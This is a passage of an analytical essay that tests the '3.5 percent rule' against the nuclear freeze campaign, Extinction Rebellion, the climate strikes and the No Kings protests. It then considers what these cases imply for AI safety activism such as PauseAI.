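Much of the group's material left these doubts out. Matthews found a page on which the American branch claimed that once 3.5 percent of a population joins in sustained resistance, "governments inevitably concede or collapse under the pressure". A video by the New York group displayed the words "3.5% Participation = Always Successful". The movement also cited lower figures. Speaker's notes for its standard recruitment talk gave 1 to 3 percent, and Gail Bradbrook, a co-founder, told an interviewer that, according to the research, between 1 and 3.4 percent was needed.

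Roger Hallam, another founder, conceded in a video that victory was not guaranteed but said that claiming it would not happen was "completely social scientifically illiterate". He added that it was happening in a Western democracy for the first time. Matthews notes that these two statements conflict, because research on past campaigns can't have tested something that had never happened.

The claim shaped what Extinction Rebellion did. If 3.5 percent is enough, organisers can concentrate on a committed minority and accept that most people dislike them. In 2023 The New World, a British magazine, described the group as trying to make 3.5 percent of the country care very deeply, without winning over the majority. Chenoweth gave almost the opposite advice, warning that movements need to build a broader constituency.

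Matthews is a member of Extinction Rebellion in New Zealand and calls his article sympathetic critique. His main objection is that the original dataset has no campaigns for social or environmental reform in Western liberal democracies. It has no nonviolent campaigns at all from the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy, all countries where Extinction Rebellion was active. He argues that an autocrat can do little about a mass movement except repress it, which may drive away the regime's own supporters. An elected government can adopt some of the movement's demands, give its leaders official positions or pass laws that limit protest, as Britain's did in response to Just Stop Oil.

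Resilience, an environmental website, reported in 2019 that Hallam and Rupert Read, an Extinction Rebellion spokesperson, also cited the American civil rights movement and Indian independence as models for mass arrests. The civil rights movement is the closer precedent because it won reforms from an elected government, but it is not in the dataset. The dataset does include India's campaign, which aimed to end foreign rule.

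Matthews thinks the claim drew Extinction Rebellion away from tactics that might have worked better, including lobbying, school strikes, blockades of fossil fuel companies and local campaigns for climate emergency declarations. By June 2020, 1,732 jurisdictions in 30 countries had made such declarations. But a declaration is easy for a council to make, and he offers no data showing that any of these tactics succeeds more often than mass disruption. His criticism shows that research didn't guarantee the group's strategy would work, but not that the strategy was wrong.

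A protest tactic can spread without working. In the 1980s, American students built replica shantytowns on campus to press their colleges to sell investments linked to apartheid South Africa. The tactic was popular and attracted the press, but colleges with shantytowns sold their investments more slowly than colleges without them. The shantytowns did not necessarily cause the delay, since students may have built them where administrators were most stubborn. Still, other students copied the tactic because it got attention, without evidence that it had changed any college's policy.

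Read raised doubts inside the movement in 2019. He observed that successful campaigns had tried to speak to a broad part of the population and had reached 3.5 percent as a side effect.

One climate protest did reach the threshold. On 27 September 2019 an estimated 170,000 people, almost exactly 3.5 percent of the population, joined the school strike in New Zealand. Greenpeace New Zealand announced that this was "enough to change our world". The dataset's definition of success works for campaigns against a dictator, who has either fallen within a year or not, but it suits a protest like this badly. The strikers wanted deep cuts in emissions over decades, and no event within a year could have settled whether they had won.

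### The protests against Donald Trump

The largest attempts to reach the threshold have been in the United States. Organisers of protests against President Trump commonly say "We're trying to reach 3.5 percent", according to The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?* (2026). Reaching it would take about 12 million people.

Wikipedia's *March 2026 No Kings protests* gives the organisers' totals for three nationwide days of protest: 5 million people in June 2025, 7 million in October and more than 8 million on 28 March 2026, at over 3,300 events. The March protest was the largest single day of protest in US history, but its turnout was about 2.3 percent of Americans, a third below the 3.5 percent target. Growth also slowed, from 40 percent in the four months to October to about 14 percent in the five months to March. If turnout kept growing at the slower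 rate, it would not reach 12 million, or 3.5 percent of Americans, until the middle of 2027.

These protests fit the dataset better than climate or AI campaigns do, because many participants see themselves as resisting authoritarian rule. But the United States still holds competitive elections, so Trump's opponents can try to vote his party out. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a study of countries in this position, covering 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which democracy had begun to erode. Nearly 70 percent ended in full authoritarian rule, although most countries where democracy broke down in the past 30 years eventually recovered it. The figures do not show how many of those countries had large protests, so they are little help in judging whether protest works.

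The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treats 3.5 percent as a strong predictor of success. It also describes what it considers a partial victory with participation well below that level. After weeks of organised opposition in one state, the Trump administration withdrew some of its immigration agents and the president dismissed Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary. Even if the protesters caused both decisions, the dataset's rules would count them as limited success at most, because the campaign had not achieved its wider aims.

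Researchers also measure how widely a protest spreads. Harvard's Ash Center found that nearly 38 percent of American counties had at least one protest in June 2025, close to the level during the Black Lives Matter protests in the summer of 2020. The National Walkout to Freeze AI reached 50 cities and campuses in October 2026. Even if each was in a different county, the walkout reached less than 2 percent of the roughly 3,100 U.S. counties.

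### Distance from the threshold

The table compares the largest protests with the turnout that 3.5 percent would have required in the same country and year.

| Protest | Turnout | Share of population | Turnout needed for 3.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze rally, New York, June 1982 | 750,000 to 1 million | 0.3 to 0.4 percent | 8.1 million |
| Extinction Rebellion, London bridges, November 2018 | 6,000 (organisers) | 0.009 percent | 2.3 million |
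| Fridays for Future, Britain, September 2019 | 350,000 (organisers) | 0.5 percent | 2.3 million |
| Fridays for Future, Germany, September 2019 | 1.4 million (organisers) | 1.7 percent | 2.9 million |
| Climate strike, New Zealand, September 2019 | 170,000 | 3.5 percent | 170,000 |
| No Kings, United States, March 2026 | 8 million (organisers) | 2.3 percent | 12 million |
| PauseAI march, London, November 2026 | 1,000 (organisers) | 0.0014 percent | 2.4 million |

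To reach 3.5 percent, the freeze campaign would have needed a crowd at least eight times as large as the one it drew. Extinction Rebellion, the only one of the three earlier movements to build its strategy on the claim, drew about one four-hundredth of the required number to the bridges. Any success it had came far below the threshold, so its record neither supports nor refutes the claim.

PauseAI's marches would need 11.2 doublings to grow from 1,000 people to 2.4 million. At the rate PauseAI UK has reported, one doubling every seven months, that would take about six and a half years, until mid-2033. Starting from 500 people, the lower figure used earlier for the November march, would add seven months.

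The projected date depends much more on the doubling time than on the size of the starting crowd. Doubling every five months would reach the 3.5 percent threshold in the summer of 2031, and doubling every twelve months would reach it in early 2038. None of the earlier movements grew that steadily, so these dates mainly show how much growth the threshold would require. The million marchers in Westminster that Joseph Miller imagines after an AI catastrophe would be 1.4 percent of the British population, less than half the threshold.

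Chenoweth's dataset includes only campaigns with at least 1,000 observed participants. PauseAI's November march only just reached that threshold, and on the lower estimate of attendance, British AI safety activism would still be too small to be included.

### Companies, treaties and the missing population

It is unclear which population the 3.5 percent should be measured against for AI safety activism. PauseAI wants a binding international treaty. The United States and China together have about 1.7 billion people, and 3.5 percent of that is around 60 million. Very few people could safely march in China, where the authorities suppress independent protest. The nuclear freeze campaign also needed the agreement of two governments, and its supporters could press only the American one. Even if 3.5 percent of Americans, about 8 million people at the time, had marched, the Soviet government would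 have had no direct reason to sign.

The 3.5 percent claim applies even less well to AI companies, because they do not govern anyone. Stop AI's blockades and the hunger strikes of 2025 targeted particular firms, whose customers and investors are spread over many countries, so no single country's population could bring a company down by refusing to cooperate.

Chenoweth's explanations for the power of large crowds also apply unevenly. A mass protest does economic and political damage, shows that the public sympathises, and persuades members of the elite or security forces to switch sides. In Serbia in 2000, some police officers disobeyed an order to shoot at demonstrators, and one explained, "I knew my kids would be in the crowd." A British government doesn't need soldiers willing to fire on marchers in order to refuse to pause AI. It can wait for the crowd to go home, unless it expects to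 lose the next election over the issue.

The staff of the AI companies are probably the nearest equivalent to those police officers. A few thousand people with rare skills build the most advanced models, so losing several hundred of them would hurt a company more than a large march by outsiders. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was a defection of this kind. But it came before PauseAI's largest march and brought people to the movement, whereas in Chenoweth's account defections usually follow the crowd.

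A campaign for independence can stop when the country becomes independent, but a pause on AI won within a year of a peak protest would still have to hold for years, across changes of government, while the commercial reasons to break it remained.

Some AI demands are more conventional. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI development would require one legislature to pass one law, and activists could tell within a year or two whether it had passed. But even that would be a reform in a democracy, and the original dataset leaves out such cases.

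### Size and success below the threshold

A campaign's size may still help it succeed. The best evidence from the dataset comes from statistical models of all the campaigns with enough information, not just the few that passed 3.5 percent. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-ran the models in Chenoweth and Stephan's book. One of the fullest models covered 134 campaigns and included peak participation, the country's population, repression, the type of campaign and how democratic the state was.

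In that model, larger campaigns were more likely to succeed (coefficient 0.39, standard error 0.12), and campaigns in more populous countries were less likely to (−0.46, standard error 0.18). Both variables are logarithms, and their coefficients are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, so doubling both the size of the campaign and the country's population leaves the odds of success almost unchanged. This supports Chenoweth's choice to measure crowds as a share of the population.

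If the model is logistic, the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome, doubling a crowd in the same country multiplies the odds of success by about 1.3, and a tenfold increase multiplies them by 2.4. A campaign with a 1 percent chance of success at 1,000 people would have about a 2.4 percent chance at 10,000 and a 17 percent chance at 2.4 million, which is still far from a guarantee. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the starting chance for AI safety activism and the model describes revolutions. The model also assumes that the odds rise smoothly, so it cannot show whether they jump at 3.5 percent.

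Dworschak studied the advantage of nonviolence over violence and found that adding just one failed nonviolent campaign to the 134 was usually enough to make that advantage statistically insignificant. Such campaigns are probably missing from the dataset, because historians and journalists notice failed armed revolts more readily than failed peaceful ones. An earlier critic listed 13 South American campaigns that the dataset had left out. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

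These gaps matter less for the link between size and success. A protest by 3.5 percent of a country is hard to overlook, so most of the missing failures were probably small. Including them would lower the success rate of small campaigns and strengthen the link.

A more serious problem is that crowds grow when people expect to win. In the Boulder talk, Chenoweth described looking out of the window on the night of a demonstration, staying in if there were six people in the square and perhaps joining if there were 6,000. A government that is already weakening will face larger protests than a secure one, and will also fall more often. Some of the correlation must come from this, so a movement that increased its turnout only by organising better should expect a smaller gain than the model implies.

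Studies of how protests affect votes are a closer guide for a movement in a democracy. Chenoweth said in March 2026 that large protests are also associated with later electoral gains, according to The Cause's *No Kings protesters are firing up a movement built to win*. Gethin and Pons mostly found no such gains in the United States, but the German climate strikes seem to have won the Greens some votes, though at most 1.7 percent of the population took part. If AI protests work the same way, each extra thousand marchers would help very slightly, even when turnout is far below 2.4 million.

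## Case histories of what the earlier movements changed

None of the three movements got everything it asked for, but governments moved toward their goals during or after the protests. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze, but from 1987 they signed treaties that cut their nuclear arsenals. Britain adopted a net-zero law nine weeks after Extinction Rebellion's April 2019 protest ended, with a deadline 25 years later than the group wanted. Germany announced a climate package on the day of the largest school strike. All these governments had other reasons to act, so the order of events is better evidence of a movement's influence than crowd size.

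### The freeze in Congress

The freeze reached Congress earlier than Randall Forsberg had planned. Wittner reports that under the strategy she helped draw up for 1980 to 1984, the campaign would win over peace groups, then larger interest groups and the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. But in March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced that they would introduce a freeze resolution. The campaign was 23 months old, and its New York rally was still three months away. According to Maar, Hatfield had proposed a narrower freeze in 1979, before Forsberg published her Call. The campaign gave his existing idea a large following.

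The House of Representatives passed a version of the freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*). The debate had taken more than 40 hours over seven weeks, and Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported that both supporters and opponents claimed victory. Both could because the text called for an immediate freeze but left negotiators to "decide when and how" to achieve one. The resolution was also non-binding. Reagan's supporters had added a clause that would end any freeze unless reductions followed within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Reagan opposed the resolution but welcomed the amendments (Reagan Library, 1983). The Senate rejected the freeze that November.

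Maar argues that politicians undermined the freeze campaign by adopting its demand. Endorsing a freeze was popular, and a vague resolution let members of Congress do so without giving up any weapons. Within weeks of the House vote, Congress approved money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a real freeze would have stopped. Cortright agrees that the amendments left the resolution muddled, but adds that the campaign had little choice but to go along once members of Congress had taken up the idea.

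In the 1984 election, all the major Democratic candidates endorsed the freeze, but Walter Mondale, who won the nomination, did not make arms control a defining issue. Freeze Voter '84, the campaign's electoral arm, failed to defeat Reagan, who by then was presenting himself as a peace candidate. The sociologist David Meyer calls Reagan a "born-again arms controller" in *Froze and reversed the arms race* (Politics Outdoors).

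The votes on the resolution and the missile support Maar's argument. But a stronger resolution would probably have changed little, because Republicans controlled the Senate and Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it. Congress had more influence through the budget. The administration wanted 200 MX missiles and got 50. Wittner writes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that senators would fund even those only in return for a strong commitment to disarmament. Cortright credits a separate five-year campaign against the MX with helping to force the cut. From 1985, freeze activists also lobbied Congress to stop funding nuclear tests, and after several years it did. Most of this work took place after the crowds had shrunk.

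### The White House response

The Reagan administration took the freeze campaign seriously from the spring of 1982. Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies. He told them and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. In every city, they were to speak at a college, on drive-time radio, to a civic group and on another talk show. The administration denied at the time that it was campaigning against the freeze referendums.

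Officials also discussed how to take over the movement's message. James Cicconi, an assistant to the White House chief of staff, argued in a memo that they could not co-opt much of the movement unless they adopted "freeze language". Red Cavaney, another official, advised against deriding the movement's supporters, whose beliefs might have strong moral roots.

On 17 April 1982 Reagan said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters he was with them. But he kept attacking the campaign. In October he said people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze, and in November he blamed "foreign agents" for helping to start it. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the movement.

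Reagan's April address came two months before the New York rally, so the largest crowd cannot have caused the change of tone. Kennedy and Hatfield had announced their resolution in March, Vermont's town meetings had just voted, and Cavaney was warning of large demonstrations that summer. The White House seems to have responded to support in Congress, churches and small towns, and to the crowds it expected. Some conservatives thought the response had backfired. Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative campaign committee, complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

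Reagan's plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, is harder to interpret. He announced it in March 1983, during the House debate on the freeze, and surprised even his secretary of state, George Shultz. Maar shows that some of Reagan's allies hoped a shield would defeat the movement. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him in July 1982 partly as a reply to freeze supporters, and a writer at the Heritage Foundation predicted that missile defence would "undercut the freeze crusade". These documents are better evidence of what Reagan's allies wanted than of his own motives. The Nation considers the wish to co-opt the freeze well documented and Reagan's desire to abolish nuclear weapons sincere. Both could be true. Whatever his motives, the plan gave him an answer to people who feared nuclear war but distrusted the Soviet Union.

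### From softer language to treaties

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, five and a half years after the New York rally. It eliminated both countries' ground-based intermediate-range missiles. START I, which reduced their long-range weapons, followed in 1991. The freeze campaign merged with another peace group in 1987.

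Wittner argues that the movement still deserves much of the credit, mainly because of its effect on the people around Reagan. Members of Congress would not fund new missiles without serious negotiations. European leaders, facing huge protests at home, pressed Washington for an agreement. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told Shultz that if things got "hotter and hotter" he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons, and in January 1984 he called for this in a conciliatory speech. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, recalled that fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" for Reagan that year.

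Much of this evidence comes from officials' memoirs and from interviews Wittner conducted years later. People misremember, but officials who had fought the freeze had little reason to exaggerate its influence. Their testimony explains fairly well why the administration negotiated, but less well why the negotiations succeeded.

The American campaign also shares the credit with the European one. In November 1981, before most Americans could have heard of the freeze, Reagan announced the "zero option", under which neither side would have intermediate-range missiles in Europe. He later wrote that the idea came from "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". An American official joked to a European campaigner that the administration had taken it from the protesters' banners. Some officials said they had proposed it because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which would let the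 American deployment go ahead. When Gorbachev offered in February 1987 to negotiate on these missiles separately from the missile shield, the administration could hardly withdraw its own proposal. Shultz said that doing so would have been "political dynamite". Protest may therefore have mattered most by pushing the government into a public position that it could not easily abandon after the protests had subsided.

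Accounts that give Gorbachev most of the credit start from the change of leadership in Moscow. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) calls Reagan Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable partner" and argues that trust between the two men mattered more than the American arms build-up. Gorbachev said the Soviet Union had not feared the missile shield, and his closest aide doubted that American military pressure had played any role. Knopf (2004) points out in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?* that Reagan faced four Soviet leaders and only Gorbachev responded with major concessions. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had absorbed the Western peace movement's ideas and followed its advice. Gorbachev said his "new thinking" had taken in the demands of anti-war organisations, though he had reason to say so because he was seeking Western goodwill.

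Other historians see the treaties as Reagan's own achievement. William Inboden, whose book several historians debated in Passport (2023), argues that Reagan deliberately combined pressure with conciliation and was indispensable to ending the Cold War. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, Reagan had expressed most of the ideas in his January 1984 speech years earlier. If so, the protests may have affected when he gave the speech more than what he believed.

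Griffith (2025) disputes the movement's influence most directly, in a review of *Dreams for a Decade* by the historian Stephanie Freeman. Freeman concludes that grassroots activists and government leaders together turned arms control from limiting weapons to reducing them. Griffith thinks she exaggerates the activists' part. Reagan rejected their strategy, put hundreds of new missiles in Europe and then traded them away for the removal of the Soviet ones. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and given the United States none of its own to trade. Griffith also says the administration never wavered from the zero option, but by Wittner's account Shultz persuaded Reagan to shelve it in early 1983 and offer equal deployments instead. Griffith's point about bargaining does not depend on that claim, and it is a serious objection to counting the INF Treaty as the freeze campaign's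 victory.

Knopf's middle position fits the evidence best. He accepts that the United States never offered the Soviet Union a freeze, but finds that protest led the Reagan administration to stop talking about winning a nuclear war and to begin negotiations earlier than it had intended. He thinks this made it easier for Soviet leaders to choose a reformer and for Gorbachev to argue for concessions. He infers this partly from other conflicts, in which a mixture of firmness and cooperation has worked better than threats alone. The effect on Soviet politics is plausible, but much less certain than the effect on Reagan's language.

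### Britain's climate emergency and net-zero law

In Britain the policy changes came much faster. The table starts in the last days of Extinction Rebellion's protest, which ended on 25 April.

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April | The energy minister, Claire Perry, answers MPs' questions about climate policy and the protests |
| Late April | The Scottish and Welsh governments declare climate emergencies |
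| 1 May | The House of Commons declares a climate emergency |
| 2 May | The Committee on Climate Change recommends net-zero emissions by 2050 |
| 12 June | Theresa May, the prime minister, announces a 2050 net-zero target |
| 27 June | The target becomes law |

The emergency declaration is Extinction Rebellion's clearer success. It was part of the group's first demand, and the Commons approved it six days after the protest ended. The Australian broadcaster ABC called it a "spectacular success" but noted that it did not require the government to do anything. Dozens of councils had already made such declarations, according to DeSmog's *Climate Emergency*, so the protest sped up something that had begun locally.

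The net-zero law has a stronger rival explanation. The Committee on Climate Change, the government's official adviser, prepared the target after ministers asked for its advice in October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's launch. *The UK becomes first major economy to set net-zero climate goal* (Evans, 2019) traces the request to the 2015 Paris Agreement. The idea of net zero predates that agreement. *Net zero* (Climate Home News, 2019) describes a 2013 meeting in Scotland where about 30 lawyers, diplomats, financiers and activists, including the head of the UN climate body, worked on a plan to stop dangerous climate change.

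Perry made a similar point in Parliament while the protesters were still on the streets, saying that Britain was the first industrialised economy to ask for advice on net zero (House of Commons, *Climate Action and Extinction Rebellion*, 2019). The committee's report was due nine days later, so the April protest came too late to have much influence on its analysis.

Supporters of the target had also worked through ordinary politics. The Climate Coalition, an alliance of mainstream groups, delivered a petition with almost 750,000 names to Downing Street, and when May announced the target, she mentioned the groups that had written to her. By the time the report appeared, some MPs wanted net zero by 2050, including Conservatives who had campaigned for Brexit, according to All Our Yesterdays' *Committee on Climate Change report on net zero by 2050* (2023).

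But none of this guaranteed that the government would accept the committee's advice, or do so within six weeks. Rutter, in *Net zero target should not be slipped through without proper debate*, mentions the protests, the committee's finding that the cost would be small, and a departing prime minister "in search of a legacy". These causes probably worked together. The committee provided a respectable target, the protests made it urgent, and May had little time left to adopt it. The Climate Change Act of 2008 already required an 80 percent cut by 2050, so ministers could change the target through secondary legislation, which needs far less parliamentary time than a new act.

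Jonathon Porritt, a veteran environmentalist, wrote in *A Great Big Shout-Out to Extinction Rebellion!* that Extinction Rebellion had transformed the politics of climate change in 11 days. But the group had demanded net zero by 2025, and its *Statement on the Committee on Climate Change report* (2019) responded to the 2050 date with "We may as well not have a target at all." More than a year after the 2050 target became law, the Institute for Government's *Net zero* concluded that Britain had not yet confronted the scale of the task. A government can adopt a distant target quickly because its successors will have to do most of the work.

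### Germany's climate package

The German government announced its climate package on 20 September 2019, during the largest of the school strikes. Ministers had been negotiating the package for months, so that day's marches cannot have shaped it. Earlier strikes could have, because 300,000 people had marched in Germany in March and voters had since become much more concerned about the environment. But the governing parties had promised a climate law in their coalition agreement of early 2018, before Greta Thunberg's first strike, and Germany had European emissions targets to meet.

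The package included a carbon price on fuel for transport and heating, starting at €10 a tonne in 2021. Fridays for Future activists rejected it as far too weak. In December, after negotiations with the state governments, many of which included the Greens, the starting price rose to €25. The increase suggests that elected allies could win changes that the strike alone had not, though the strikes may have given those allies more leverage.

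By organisers' counts, the September strikes in Germany drew four times as many people as those in Britain, and more than 200 times as many as Extinction Rebellion had on the Thames bridges. Yet protesters in both countries got measures that were already in preparation and that they considered inadequate. In these cases, how far the government had already moved towards acting was a better guide to the result than the size of the crowd.

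### Harrison's estimates

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimated how many percentage points protest added to the chance of each outcome in several campaigns, meaning the chance with protests minus the chance without them. The last column of the table is 100 minus that estimate, which is the highest the chance could have been without protests. For example, if protests added 40 points, the chance without them was at most 60 percent.

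| Outcome | Points added by protest | Highest possible chance without protest |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan's move towards a freeze | 20 to 40 | 60 to 80 percent |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5 to 15 | 85 to 95 percent |
| Specific British emissions policies, 2019 | 40 to 70 | 30 to 60 percent |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 | 50 to 70 percent |
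| Stricter international rules on ozone-destroying chemicals from 1990 | 1 to 10 | 90 to 99 percent |

These ranges are Harrison's own judgements. He calls them confidence intervals, but he did not calculate them from data, and another reader of the same histories could reasonably choose quite different numbers. He spent two to four hours on each case, asked experts what he had missed, and disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests.

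The two estimates for the freeze are at least consistent with each other. At the middle of each range, protest made Reagan's shift 30 percentage points more likely and the treaties 10 points more likely. If protest affected the treaties only by changing Reagan's position, his shift must have raised their chance by about 33 points. Gorbachev could also have had a large effect on the treaties.

Harrison's British estimate of 40 to 70 percentage points looks too high if it refers to the 2050 target itself. At the top of that range, Britain would have had at most a 30 percent chance of adopting the target without the protests, which is hard to believe when the official adviser was about to recommend it. In his text, Harrison claims more modestly that Extinction Rebellion probably brought the 2050 pledge forward by one to three years and led some councils to aim for 2030 instead. The estimate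 is easier to defend for those changes, particularly the councils' earlier dates.

### Conditions for AI safety activism

Harrison thinks protest did much more to change Reagan's position than to bring about the nuclear treaties. The freeze campaign could push Reagan towards negotiations but then had to wait for a Soviet leader who would make concessions. PauseAI also wants a treaty, which China would have to agree to, whereas Britain could adopt a net-zero target alone. The INF Treaty came 92 months after Forsberg published her Call. On the same schedule, AI safety activism would see its first treaty in December 2030. Activists who expect dangerous AI sooner than that need faster results than the freeze got.

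Two powerful senators from different parties, Kennedy and Hatfield, also took up the freeze's demand within two years. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his bill to pause advanced AI development 41 months after PauseAI's launch. Unlike the freeze resolution the House passed in 1983, his bill would be binding, which probably makes it harder to pass.

Congress diluted the demand to "freeze the arms race", even though the freeze campaign had it in its name. Legislators could dilute "Pause AI", which is just as simple, in the same way. They could endorse a pause but leave regulators to decide when it starts, or apply it only to systems more powerful than any company plans to build. PauseAI UK hopes that having the demand in its name will protect against this.

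Industry opposition is likely to be stronger than it was to Britain's net-zero target, which gave companies three decades to adjust. A pause would immediately stop AI companies from developing their most valuable products. Harrison notes that the chemical company DuPont came to support limits on ozone-destroying chemicals when it saw a market for substitutes, and AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell. Genetically modified crops are a more hopeful precedent. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, but European protesters helped bring about a moratorium within a few years. The pro-AI political funds launched in 2025 started with a comparable sum.

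Small groups can gain access to politicians without large protests. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by 63 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. PauseAI UK's largest protest until then had drawn 40 to 75 people. Several signatories later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that the group had proposed. Its volunteers sent every MP a briefing beforehand and drafted some of the speeches.

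Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a few months after the letter. The letter may have contributed, but so may press coverage, pressure from the institute or the company's own plans. Nobody has published evidence that would separate these causes. The letter also asked for much less than a pause. A politician could sign it simply because they thought companies should keep their promises, much as a member of Congress could vote for the 1983 resolution and then for the MX. PauseAI UK's access to politicians was also uneven. It held a screening in Parliament that October of a documentary about AI legislation, and only one or two MPs seem to have come.
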